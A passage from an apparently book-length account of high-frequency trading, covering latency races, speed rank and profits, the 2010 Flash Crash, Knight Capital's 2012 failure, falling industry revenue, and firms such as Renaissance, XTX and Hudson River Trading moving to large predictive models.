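The average race was worth about half a tick per share, or roughly £2 in total. Ten seconds after the race, 29 percent of the winners had a loss. The signals were therefore noisier than the model assumes, and a firm could gain by working out in advance which races to skip.

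Six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of both the wins and the losses. Firms that lost a race kept competing. A firm had to spend on speed to compete at all, but which of the competing firms won a particular race was often close to luck.

Four of these six firms mostly sniped. In races, they took about five times as much volume from other traders' quotes as they supplied through their own. The other two supplied more than they took and made 61 percent of the successful cancellations. Firms outside the six had posted 58 percent of the quotes that were sniped in races.

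These slower firms can survive in the model, but they only break even. In the example with 20 investors and 2 jumps, a slow market maker never cancels in time and loses the full 9.1 cents a minute to snipers, but it collects the same amount from investors.

Aquilina and colleagues compared race profits with what investors paid to trade immediately. They measured that cost by the effective spread, the distance between the price of a trade and the midpoint of the best bid and offer, which averaged just over 3 basis points (hundredths of a percent). Race profits came to 0.53 basis points of the volume traded outside races, so removing the races would cut the cost of immediate trading by about 17 percent.

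All these figures depend on how close together two messages must be to count as a race.

| Window for a race | Races a day per FTSE 100 share | Share of all volume in races | Fall in trading cost without races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 7% |
| Main estimate, usually just under 200 microseconds | 537 | 21% | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | 28% |
| 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 42% |

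The wider windows include races among firms that are fast but not the fastest. They also include more traders who were responding to the first trade itself, so the main estimate is safer.

Across Britain, race profits came to about £60 million a year. Aquilina and colleagues estimated the worldwide total by assuming that race profits bear a similar relation to trading volume and price movements on all stock exchanges. They arrived at roughly $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The relation was close in London, where volume alone explained 81 percent of the daily variation in race profits, but it is an assumption for every other exchange. The $5 billion also doesn't subtract what the firms spend on towers, chips and engineers.

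The London records contain messages but no program code, so they don't directly show how elaborate the winning programs were. Races are also more likely to involve simple signals, because by definition at least two participants had to reach the same conclusion within half a millisecond. A firm that bought on a forecast nobody else had made would not appear in a race. About four fifths of the volume was traded outside races, and these figures don't show what kind of program did well there.

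Some speed contests also look like ordinary trades in the records, because one firm was so far ahead that its rivals saw the quote disappear before they could send an order.

### Rank, revenue and survival

The model predicts that a firm's income depends on its speed rank among competitors, not on its latency in microseconds. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, using Swedish data on 16 high-frequency firms in 25 large stocks from 2010 to 2014, across all the venues where those stocks traded. To measure a firm's latency, they timed how quickly it started a trade of its own after somebody traded against its standing order in the same stock, and took a value close to its fastest such reaction each month.

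Firms outside the five fastest earned about 10,900 kronor a day. Those among the five fastest earned about 15,500 more, and the single fastest earned another 24,600, for a total of about 51,000 kronor (roughly $6,500). Once Baron and colleagues took rank into account, latency itself explained little of the difference in earnings.

The fastest firms earned more because they made more trades; their earnings per krona traded were not reliably higher. Firms that controlled risk more carefully, by keeping the positions they built up during the day small relative to their trading volume, also earned more, and the difference was about as large as the advantage of being fastest.

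Fast firms may also have better staff or better strategies, so Baron and colleagues looked at what happened when speeds changed. The Stockholm exchange offered a faster connection inside its data centre in March 2011 and another in September 2012. Some firms upgraded and others did not. Three firms moved up the speed ranking and four moved down. Revenue rose in both groups, but more among the firms that moved up, and trading volume fell among those that moved down. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only seven firms and each chose whether to upgrade.

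Over the five years, the fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds to about 10. The five fastest firms averaged more than 1,280 microseconds at the start and had nearly caught up with the leader by the end. Despite these gains in speed, the 16 firms' total revenue rose slightly and stayed about as concentrated in a few of them. However, profits in the wider industry had fallen by 2017.

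*The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2012) found similar concentration in Chicago, in the most heavily traded S&P 500 futures contract. The 65 high-frequency firms trading it made more than $23 million in total in August 2010, before most of their costs. Firms that started most of their own trades earned about $45,000 a day each, and those that mainly waited for others to trade with them earned about $2,500.

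The more aggressive firms made their money mainly on positions they held while between 1,000 and 100,000 transactions took place in the market. About 70 contracts changed hands each second, so even 1,000 transactions would have taken at least 14 seconds on average. A firm that holds a position for that long needs some idea of where the price is going, so the biggest earners among the fast traders seem to have been forecasting over short periods as well as reacting quickly.

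The Chicago firms had a median Sharpe ratio of 4.5 that month. In Sweden the median was 1.61, but the top tenth of firms had ratios of about 11 or more. By the rule that it takes about 4/S² years to distinguish skill from luck, where S is the Sharpe ratio, a firm with a ratio of 11 would need eight or nine trading days, a firm at the Chicago median about fifty, and a firm at the Swedish median roughly a year and a half.

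A Swedish firm's Sharpe ratio in one month was also a good predictor of its ratio in the next, which would not happen if luck decided the ranking. New firms were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave. Entrants to the Chicago market also did worse, and the 2012 paper offers two explanations. Established firms may have built up experience and equipment that newcomers lacked. Or they may be the survivors of earlier groups of entrants, most of which failed in the same way, in which case the survivors need not have improved with time.

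Selection did not remove every slow firm. Only about half of the Swedish firms reacted at close to the fastest speeds, and some took up to half a second. Baron and colleagues suggest that these firms may have been using their computers to combine information from news or from other traders' orders. The average latency of all 16 firms stayed near 25 milliseconds for five years. That could mean that slower, more analytical firms had found a lasting place in the market, or that new slow firms kept replacing those that left.

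### Measurements since London

The London records are now more than ten years old, and nobody has published a similar count for another big stock exchange, mainly because the data are hard to get. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) notes that exchanges keep their message data private and that researchers may need a regulator's powers to get them. By contrast, anyone can see failed attempts on blockchains, the public ledgers on which people trade crypto-assets.

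Newer work on traditional exchanges therefore has to infer races from incomplete evidence. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examines the public data feed of CME, the Chicago futures exchange, and finds separate transactions only a few microseconds apart. Races are the leading explanation, but the second transaction might instead be a reaction to the first, or the exchange's systems might be releasing orders in bunches. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know when each participant's order reached the exchange.

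*Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) counts opportunities instead of races. It records one whenever the midpoint between the best bid and offer rises more than a tick above the previous best offer or falls more than a tick below the previous best bid. Anyone who had traded at the old quote would have made money. The method works with ordinary quote data, but it cannot show whether anyone tried to take the opportunity or how many firms were too late.

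Slow public data give fast traders a further advantage in the United States. According to *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026), the exchanges' direct feeds deliver a price change within tens of microseconds. The official feed, which combines quotes from all exchanges, took about 1,128 microseconds in 2015 and 2016 but has since become faster. The paper also cites research on British dark pools, private trading venues that display no quotes and take their prices from exchanges. When those prices were stale, high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of the trade 96 to 99 percent of the time. The London count misses these profits because it covers races at only one exchange.

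The race has also sped up more recently on crypto-asset exchanges. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) tracks a form of arbitrage that takes two trades in succession. When the first trade filled a standing order on Binance, a large crypto exchange, the second at first mostly followed 70 to 80 milliseconds later. The gap later fell below 10 milliseconds for almost all of the volume. The profit from each pair of trades fell over the same period, and growing competition would explain both changes. In American markets, by contrast, Budish and colleagues found that opportunities kept their size while the traders got faster. Their model assumes that price jumps come from outside the market and that competition cannot make them smaller, which may be less true of gaps between prices on a single exchange.

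### Whether fast traders make trading cheaper

Defenders of high-frequency trading argue that it has made markets cheaper and more efficient for everyone else, and they have good evidence. Research from 2011, cited in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. Firms can use a program to track hundreds of related prices and update quotes instead of paying a trader to cover each stock, and competition leads them to pass part of the saving on to investors.

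Aquilina and colleagues accept that electronic trading brought clear improvements. They add that most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when firms still measured latency in milliseconds. The benefits of replacing people with programs therefore do not justify the later spending on the last few microseconds.

A defender of faster trading could reply that a faster market maker cancels more of its stale quotes in time and can therefore quote a narrower spread. The Swedish data support the first claim, since the five fastest firms kept about half a basis point more of the spread than slower firms when acting as market makers. In the model, however, the spread does not change when everyone's speed improves equally, because snipers gain as much as market makers.

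The sums are small for any one investor. In Sweden, high-frequency firms together earned revenue equal to between 0.11 and 0.43 basis points of the volume traded by everyone else, less than a tenth of the cost of crossing the spread. Aquilina and colleagues judge that ordinary households saving for retirement have no reason to worry about amounts this small. But a pension fund that trades billions of pounds' worth of shares a year would immediately notice a 17 percent cut in the cost of trading.

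## Fast market makers under stress and falling profits, 2010 to 2017

Most fast trading firms are private and publish no accounts, but three American market makers, GETCO, Knight Capital and Virtu Financial, have disclosed their finances. GETCO, based in Chicago, had to do so when it merged with Knight, a listed company, to form KCG in 2013. Virtu, based in New York, did so to sell shares to the public, and bought KCG in 2017. All three grew by quoting prices electronically and collecting small spreads, though Knight also executed orders for clients. The period from 2010 to 2017 included a market crash, a software failure that ended Knight's independence, and a long fall in the industry's revenue.

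### How a firm can trade for years with one losing day

Virtu Financial lost money on only one of the 1,278 trading days between January 2009 and February 2014, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2014). On about four days in five, it earned between $1 million and $2 million from trading. But in early 2014 it made about 3.2 million trades a day, and 49.6 percent of them were not profitable.

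Virtu tries to hedge each position almost immediately with the same instrument or a close equivalent. If it buys shares in an index fund at the bid, it can sell futures on the same index. If the index then falls, Virtu loses about as much on the fund as it gains on the futures, and it keeps part of the spread. Sometimes the hedge costs more than the spread brings in, and Virtu loses a little on the trade.

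The large number of trades makes the daily total steady. According to figures in Virtu Financial (2015), Virtu averaged 5.3 million trades a day in 2014 and earned $435 million from trading after exchange fees and similar costs. That is about $1.7 million a day, or 33 cents a trade. Suppose a single trade's result typically varies by $100 around that average and trades are independent. Gains and losses then largely cancel, and the day's total varies by only $100 × √5,300,000, or about $230,000. Average daily income is more than seven times that, so a losing day would almost never happen.

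Virtu's actual results varied more than this. Its chart of daily income from 2009 to early 2014 implies an average of about $1.5 million and a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of about $0.5 million. Trades are not fully independent, because a quiet day reduces income from thousands of instruments at once. Even so, if daily income followed a bell curve with that average and standard deviation, Virtu would have only about two losing days in 1,278.

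Virtu said in its prospectus that it did not engage in "predictive, momentum and signal trading". If a strategy's revenue went outside preset limits, the firm's risk system froze the strategy and alerted managers. Virtu accepted that this could cost it profits in very volatile markets. The firm had reason to stress low risk to potential investors, but its daily results fit the description. Its strategies had little strategic depth, and the firm, which had 151 employees at the end of 2013, used them to trade more than 11,000 instruments in 34 countries.

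A record like this reveals little about rare, very large losses. In March 2010 the Chicago Fed (2010), a branch of the American central bank, reported that some industry experts feared a trading program might go "berserk" and cause huge losses.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Two months later, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The two federal market regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the start of the crash to a mutual fund company. To protect its shareholdings, the company started a program at 2:32 p.m. in New York to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target a selling rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

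That rule limits a seller's share of the market, but not how fast it sells. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reports that about 99 contracts changed hands each second on the previous three days. At that pace the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken well over two hours to finish. Instead it sold about 35,000 in 13 minutes, roughly five times as fast, because volume had jumped.

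Some of that volume came from fast traders buying and selling the same contracts among themselves, which the regulators compared to passing a hot potato. These trades left the contracts without a lasting owner but added to volume, so the selling program sped up. Kyle's *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (2014) includes this feedback in its account of the crash. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported at the time that some disputed the regulators' version. The data firm Nanex argued that the program had only posted standing offers and waited for buyers. Later research cited by Kirilenko and colleagues found that half of the program's orders were standing offers and half were orders to sell at the market price.

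Kirilenko and colleagues had a record of every trade in the contract, including the accounts on both sides. Among more than 15,000 accounts, they identified those that bought and sold throughout the day while holding few contracts, and classified the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounted for about a third of all trading in the three days before the crash, yet their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, even on the day of the crash. The slower market makers' combined holdings never exceeded 1,500.

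Neither group could absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts. While prices fell, investors who were reducing their positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than other investors bought. Traders who could sell shares while buying futures took most of the excess, and their share sales carried the fall into the stock market. The 16 fast accounts bought at first, but shortly before the low they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and prices fell further.

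The fast traders kept to their usual strategy during the fall. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the second-by-second relation between these traders' activity and price changes stayed much the same as on the days before, while the relation changed for the slower market makers. On ordinary days the fast accounts already traded just ahead of price changes. They accounted for 34 percent of all buying from standing offers, but 58 percent of the last 100 contracts bought before the best offer rose, a pattern consistent with sniping stale quotes.

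At 2:45:28 p.m. the order book held offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts in total, less than 1 percent of the amount that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them until an auction had set a reopening price. The futures price stabilised and soon began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. By 3:08 the futures price was almost back to its level before the drop.

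A program that planned half an hour ahead could have made a lot of money by buying near the low and waiting. In a model by Weill (2007), market makers similarly build up holdings as the selling fades and sell once prices have recovered. But at 2:45 nobody could be sure that prices would recover, and a firm's inventory limit would have stopped a clever program at the same few thousand contracts as a simple one. More deliberation would have helped only if the firm had also been willing to risk more money.

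The selling program's more basic fault was that it adjusted its selling to volume but not to price. Its designers had treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. A rule to slow down when the price fell sharply would have needed no forecast and almost no computation. The five-second halt was equally simple. The fall ended without any trading program having to become more intelligent, although one recovery can't prove that the halt worked.

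The crash also did little to drive out fast, simple market making. Virtu's chart shows no losing day in 2010, so the firm made money even on 6 May.

### Knight's 45 minutes

Knight's failure on 1 August 2012 occurred in the firm's order router, which split each client's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It did not come from a bad trading strategy. This account follows the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

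The router's servers still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Originally, a counter stopped Power Peg from sending orders once it had bought or sold all the shares the client wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange service for small investors. The new code reused an order setting, called a flag, that had once activated Power Peg.

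A technician installed the new code on only seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. When trading opened, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 client orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion worth of shares and sold short (sold without owning them) another $3.15 billion worth. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. That was more than Virtu's trading income for the whole of 2013, which was $414.5 million after exchange fees and similar costs.

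Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before trading opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error message "Power Peg disabled". The messages were not designed as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The unwanted positions collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control that could stop orders. Its main monitoring screen did not display the limits, so anyone watching it had to know them already.

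Knight's engineers then tried to find the fault while the router was still sending orders. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers began to run Power Peg too, and the problem got worse.

Knight should have disconnected the router while its staff deliberated. A program that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have detected the error without identifying its cause. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the episode.

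Speed made the error much more expensive. The SEC wrote that, without proper controls, fast order entry can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly quoted prices from test data left over from a weekend exercise and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

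Knight paid a $12 million penalty, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. It had completed its merger with GETCO three months before the SEC's order. Before the accident, Knight's net trading revenue had risen from $447 million in 2008 to $632 million in 2011, according to figures edgar.tools collects from its filings. Knight thus ceased to be an independent competitor because of a faulty installation, which is poor evidence that its trading programs were too simple or too slow.

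### How far revenue fell

The most widely quoted estimates of the industry's revenue come from Tabb Group, a consultancy. It put high-frequency trading revenue at $7.2 billion in 2009 and $1.8 billion in 2012, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *High-Frequency Trading Profits Crushed … but Danger Remains Unchecked* (2013). The Bloomberg reporters Massa and Chilton give the 2016 estimate as $1.1 billion and describe the figures as the revenue of market makers in US stocks. Several news reports repeat these numbers, but all of them rely on Tabb's estimates, and most of the firms are private.

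The firms' own accounts are firmer evidence, though they cover many countries and kinds of asset. The table combines Tabb's estimates with trading income from GETCO's restated accounts and from Knight's and Virtu's filings. The figures are in millions of dollars, before exchange fees and other costs.

| Year | Industry, US stocks (Tabb) | GETCO | Knight | Virtu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 7,200 | – | 487 | – |
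| 2010 | – | 865 | 489 | – |
| 2011 | – | 893 | 632 | – |
| 2012 | 1,800 | 526 | 50 | 582 |
| 2013 | – | – | – | 624 |
| 2014 | – | – | – | 685 |
| 2016 | 1,100 | – | – | – |

Knight's figure for 2012 reflects the August accident. GETCO had no comparable accident, but its trading income fell by 41 percent that year. Virtu's trading income rose in both 2013 and 2014.

The apparent collapse is partly due to measuring from 2009, when markets were still turbulent after the financial crisis and fast market makers had unusually good opportunities. Revenue at the Swedish high-frequency firms described earlier, whose records begin in 2010, rose slightly over the next five years.

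### Speed as a cost of entry, or calm markets

One explanation for the decline is that once every surviving firm was fast, speed was no longer an advantage but a cost of staying in business. The other is that markets became calm. When prices move less, quotes go stale less often and investors have less reason to trade. Markets Media reported that the VIX, which measures the volatility of American shares implied by option prices, averaged only 10.3 in July 2017. The analyst Richard Repetto told the publication that fast traders' results were "exponentially tied to volatility".

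These explanations make different predictions. In the speed-race model described earlier, faster equipment raises the firms' costs but leaves their combined revenue unchanged. The cost of speed can therefore explain a fall in profit, but not the fall in revenue that Tabb reported. Calmer markets can explain the fall in revenue, but they should hurt all market makers and leave their shares of trading roughly unchanged.

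GETCO's accounts fit parts of both explanations. Its net income fell from $430.4 million in 2008 to $162.7 million in 2011, according to Fox Business' *High-Speed Trader Getco Reveals 82% Dive in Profits*, while revenue fell from $1.19 billion to $915.5 million. The two declines are almost equal in dollars, so total expenses, including taxes, must have stayed near $750 million. But GETCO spent more than three times as much on co-location and fast data in the first nine months of 2012 as in all of 2008, according to its merger filing. It could not cut this spending along with its revenue and still compete on speed.

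GETCO also lost ground to competitors. Its share of US stock trading fell from about 19 percent in 2009 to about 3 percent in the second quarter of 2013, according to company figures quoted by the brokerage Themis Trading. Low volatility shrinks the whole market for fast trading, but it does not explain why a leading firm lost so much of its share. The company blamed both a growing number of electronic competitors and low volume and volatility.

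High-frequency traders as a group lost much less ground. Markets Media's *Getco Knight merger casts spotlight on automated trading* cites Tabb's estimate that their share of US stock trading fell from 61 percent in 2009 to 51 percent in 2012. Unless total trading volume fell by about 70 percent, which it did not, they were earning much less on each share. Calmer markets or competition that narrowed spreads could have caused this.

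The timing of the decline also suggests that calm markets were not the only cause. Nearly nine tenths of the drop that Tabb estimated between 2009 and 2016 had happened by 2012, well before volatility reached its lows in 2017. The most likely explanation is that the end of the crisis removed a temporary windfall, and that competition and the fixed cost of speed then kept firms from earning much in a quiet market. Eric Pritchett, head of the trading firm Potamus, described both pressures to Massa and Chilton, but said there was still "a big prize if you're the winner". The Swedish evidence on profits by latency rank supports his claim.

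Larry Tabb, the consultancy's founder, predicted that a return to normal volatility might bring industry revenue to $1 billion or $1.5 billion, but not to $2 billion or $3 billion (Business Insider, *The fastest traders on Wall Street are in trouble*, August 2017). His forecast implies that low volatility was only part of the reason revenue had fallen. Large trading firms have since reported record revenues, but by then many of them were doing much more than fast market making in US stocks, so the records are a poor test of the forecast.

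### Mergers and new lines of business

GETCO and Knight completed their merger in July 2013, forming KCG. GETCO was the buyer for accounting purposes, according to KCG's annual report. The deal combined GETCO's electronic market making with Knight's large client business. In 2017 Virtu agreed to buy KCG for about $1.4 billion, although KCG had more than five times as many employees as Virtu.

Other firms were leaving at the same time. Chopper Trading had sold assets to DRW, a larger Chicago firm, in 2015. In 2017 Teza Technologies sold some of its trading technology to Quantlab and concentrated on running a hedge fund. Mocho Trading closed after about a year. Virtu's chief executive, Doug Cifu, told a conference that low volume and volatility had created many willing sellers (Flanagan, 2017, *Virtu*).

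Virtu survived, but these pressures affected it too. Its net income fell from $197 million in 2015 to $158 million in 2016, and in mid-2017 its shares traded below their IPO price. It had far fewer staff than GETCO, and its trading income per employee was about $4.1 million in 2013, compared with about $1.3 million at GETCO in 2012. Virtu also depended less on any one market, since US stocks supplied only about a fifth of its trading income after exchange fees and similar costs. A firm with the same simple strategies but fewer markets would have had more trouble paying for its technology.

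The survivors mainly added customers and scale. Virtu wanted KCG's sales staff to persuade other traders to license Virtu's technology, and it already had an agreement that let JPMorgan trade US government bonds through its systems. Global Trading Systems had bought a market-making business on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange and hoped to sell currency and bond trading services to the companies whose shares it handled. Sun Trading formed a technology partnership with the broker Instinet. None of these moves required programs that planned further ahead or modelled their rivals better.

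Some people in the industry did recommend changing the programs themselves. Gaurav Chakravorty, who had worked at the high-frequency firm Tower Research before running the investment company qplum, told Business Insider that fast traders should give up their "single minded focus on latency". He advised them to use deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, to find patterns such as cancelled orders that predict price changes. He thought their technical skills would make the shift fairly easy, but firms whose profits were already falling would have to invest in a different kind of research.

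## Renaissance, XTX and trading on the predictions of large models

Some firms traded on forecasts long before Chakravorty recommended deep learning to the fast traders. The most successful of them, Renaissance Technologies, began trading on statistical predictions in the 1980s, when trading firms had far less computing power. Since about 2015, other firms have traded on the predictions of much larger models, and some of them now earn more in a quarter than the whole high-frequency industry was thought to earn from US stocks in all of 2009.

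### Medallion

The mathematician James Simons founded Renaissance on Long Island, and the firm has run its Medallion fund since 1988. Most of what outsiders know about the fund comes from *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), a history by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman. Zuckerman reports that Medallion earned an average of 66 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, and 39 percent after fees. The finance professor Bradford Cornell calculated that $100 growing at the pre-fee rate would have become $398.7 million over those 31 years.

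No investor could have earned that sum, because Renaissance capped the fund at about $10 billion in later years and paid out the profits. By the mid-2000s it had also returned the last outside investors' money, leaving only its staff and their associates in the fund.

The cap reflects a limit on how much money any forecast can make. Suppose a model predicts that a share will rise by 5 cents, and every 10,000 shares the fund buys add a cent to the average price it pays. If it buys 25,000 shares, it makes 2.5 cents on each, or $625. If it buys 50,000, its own purchases raise the average price by the full 5 cents and it makes nothing. However good its forecasts were, Renaissance couldn't take over the market by reinvesting its profits, so a firm's share of the money in a market is a poor guide to how well it predicts.

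Simons hired mathematicians and physicists, and in 1993 he hired two speech-recognition researchers from IBM, Robert Mercer and Peter Brown. Zuckerman describes a single model that combined many weak signals, accounted for trading costs, and typically held a position for a day or two. Mercer reportedly said that the fund was right on 50.75 percent of its trades. Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI* calls speed "secondary" in Renaissance's early success, which fits those holding periods. The firm still took speed into account. In a patent application published in 2016, Mercer and Brown described using very precise clocks to make orders arrive at several exchanges at the same time, so that fast traders could not see the first order and get ahead of the rest.

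Renaissance's profits are better documented than its methods. Zuckerman relied heavily on interviews with people who had worked at the firm, and Renaissance publishes neither its code nor Medallion's accounts. But a US Senate subcommittee investigated the fund's tax arrangements in 2014, and in 2021 Renaissance's current and former executives agreed to a tax settlement that newspapers put at up to $7 billion, which is too much to owe on ordinary trading profits.

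Renaissance also manages money for outsiders in funds that hold shares for much longer than Medallion does. According to press reports, Medallion gained 76 percent in 2020, while the largest of these funds lost about a fifth. Both could draw on much of the same expertise, so the gap suggests that Medallion's advantage was largely confined to short-term predictions and small amounts of capital.

### August 2007

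Forecasting funds can also lose money at the same time. In the second week of August 2007, many funds that traded shares on quantitative models lost heavily, although the broad market rose on the Tuesday and Wednesday. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo could not see the funds' positions, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy that probably resembled those of many funds. Each day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better.

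The strategy lost 1.16 percent on Tuesday, 2.83 percent on Wednesday and 2.86 percent on Thursday, then gained 5.92 percent on Friday. A fund with $4 of purchases and $4 of short sales for each dollar of capital would have lost about 27 percent in the first three days.

Khandani and Lo hypothesize that at least one large fund closed its positions quickly because it needed to raise cash or reduce risk. The shares it had bought fell as it sold them, and those it had sold short rose as it bought them back. Any fund with similar positions lost money on both, even though nothing had happened to the companies. Some of these funds then cut their own positions, which moved prices further in the same directions.

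Competition had made the funds more vulnerable. The simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38 percent in 1995 to 0.13 percent in 2007, so a fund had to borrow more to keep its returns up.

By Zuckerman's account, Medallion lost about a fifth of its value within days. Simons overrode the model and had the staff cut positions, although colleagues wanted to trust it. Prices recovered soon afterwards, and the fund ended the year with a large profit. Better price forecasts had not protected it, because to foresee the losses Renaissance would have needed to model how many rival funds held the same shares and how much they had borrowed.

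### XTX Markets

Alex Gerko set up XTX Markets in London in 2015. By the next year it was among the world's five largest currency traders, with 74 employees, according to Bloomberg's *Tiny Bank-Beating Trading Firm Doesn’t Use Any Human Traders* (2016). XTX spent its money on statistical models and computers instead of microwave networks, and it sometimes held positions for 10 minutes or more. Gerko's co-chief executive, Zar Amrolia, said that the real test would come in markets dominated by high-frequency traders, where a clever program would have to compete with a simpler but faster one. XTX also favoured speed bumps, which are exchange rules that delay orders to reduce the advantage of the fastest firms. It stood to gain from these rules because it had invested in models rather than speed.

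When the pound suddenly fell by as much as 6.1 percent one night in October 2016, XTX's risk controls stopped its trading. An analyst saw the alerts, consulted senior staff and restarted the algorithms shortly afterwards. People made no decisions in XTX's ordinary trading, but they were responsible for judging whether the market had changed too much for the models.

XTX has since replaced its models several times. A job advertisement, XTX Markets' *Machine Learning Performance Engineer*, lists the stages: econometric methods, then trees, then neural networks, then modern deep learning. The econometric methods gave the firm its name. In linear regression, the standard way to estimate how much weight each input deserves, the weights are

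b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X holds the past inputs, such as recent price changes, and y holds the price changes that followed. A regression of this kind gives each input a fixed weight. A tree splits the data by a series of yes-or-no conditions, so an input can matter in one situation and not in another. A deep network passes the data through many layers of simple calculations and can work out for itself which combinations of inputs are useful.

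Deep networks need far more computation. By January 2025, XTX had more than 25,000 GPUs, chips that perform many calculations in parallel. That month, XTX Markets (2025) announced plans to spend over €1 billion on data centres in Kajaani, Finland, because its needs had "outgrown available leasing options". The first opened on 24 November 2026, with 22.5 megawatts of power for computing equipment and more than €400 million already spent on construction, according to LeapRate's *XTX Markets Opens Finland Data Centre* (2026). A second is due in 2027. A third is under construction, but XTX has not secured electricity for it and blames slow permits.

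XTX's revenue rose by 44 percent in 2025 to £3.9 billion and its net profit by 33 percent to £1.7 billion, according to FX News Group's *XTX Markets sees Revenue rise 44% in banner 2025 topping £3.9 billion*. XTX lists about 300 employees, so its revenue was about £13 million per employee. Heavier spending on computers or higher pay could help explain why profit grew more slowly than revenue.

XTX began by choosing intelligence over speed, and it has evidently shown that a firm can grow very large without winning the race for microseconds. But it now wants its models to be fast too. In the same job advertisement, it seeks an engineer to speed up the models during and after training and to help design new chips for them.

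### Hudson River Trading and Citadel Securities

Hudson River Trading (HRT), an American market maker, became known for high-frequency trading before it rebuilt its forecasting around large models. Iain Dunning, its head of AI research, described the change in a podcast interview, Odd Lots' *How Hudson River Trading Actually Uses AI* (2025). Researchers used to choose inputs by hand, such as the imbalance between buy and sell orders in the book, and feed them into simple models such as linear regressions. HRT now trains large neural networks directly on the record of quotes and trades. The networks process each market event as a language model processes a piece of a word.

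Dunning considers the race to shorten cables largely over and thinks firms now compete on how good a decision they can make within a given response time. HRT has also begun to hold some positions for days. Its researcher Marc Khoury told Blockworks that much of the work is finding the best trade-offs between speed and predictive power.

Citadel Securities, the market maker founded by Ken Griffin, rents much of its computing power from Google. *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* (McMurray, October 2026) reported that the firm had greatly expanded its use of Google's own AI chips, which it considers four times as powerful as GPUs and 30 percent cheaper.

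Both firms have grown much larger. Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026) put Citadel Securities' trading revenue for 2025 at $12.2 billion, a quarter more than the year before. The firm's trading revenue then exceeded $15 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to 星島日報 (Sing Tao Daily)'s *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026). HRT earned $11.4 billion in trading revenue and $7.4 billion in net profit in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility*.

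### How a slow model can guide a fast program

A large network cannot answer within a microsecond, but it can prepare the answer. Firms keep the details secret, though what HRT and others have disclosed fits a design with three layers:

1. In a distant data centre, the firm trains a large model on years of market data. This can take days or weeks.
2. On computers near the exchange, a trained model, often smaller, reads new market events and keeps revising its forecasts.
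3. A very short program, often on a programmable chip, compares incoming prices with thresholds derived from those forecasts and sends or cancels orders.

Ioana Boier of the chipmaker NVIDIA said in Optiver's *Accelerated computing in trading, powered by NVIDIA* that the industry uses most of its accelerated computing for research rather than live trading. For live trading, an engineer at Optiver, another market maker, wants the model loaded before the data arrive. Dunning said that no neural network at HRT sends orders directly to an exchange. The model produces a plan, and separate, human-audited code checks the risks and carries it out.

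As an example of what the last layer does, suppose a share has a best bid of $99.99 and a best offer of $100.01. Each upward tick in a related futures price adds 0.6 cents to the share's value. The firm wants to gain at least 0.3 cents on a purchase, so it should buy at $100.01 only if the share is worth at least $100.013.

A firm with no forecast starts from the midpoint, $100.00, and buys only if the futures rise by at least three ticks. If a larger model has predicted a small rise and estimates the value at $100.008, a one-tick rise is enough. The short program ("buy if the futures rise by *n* ticks") is the same in both cases except for *n*.

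The firm with the forecast also buys sooner. It sends its order after the first tick, while its rival waits for the third, so its better prediction can make up for a slower connection.

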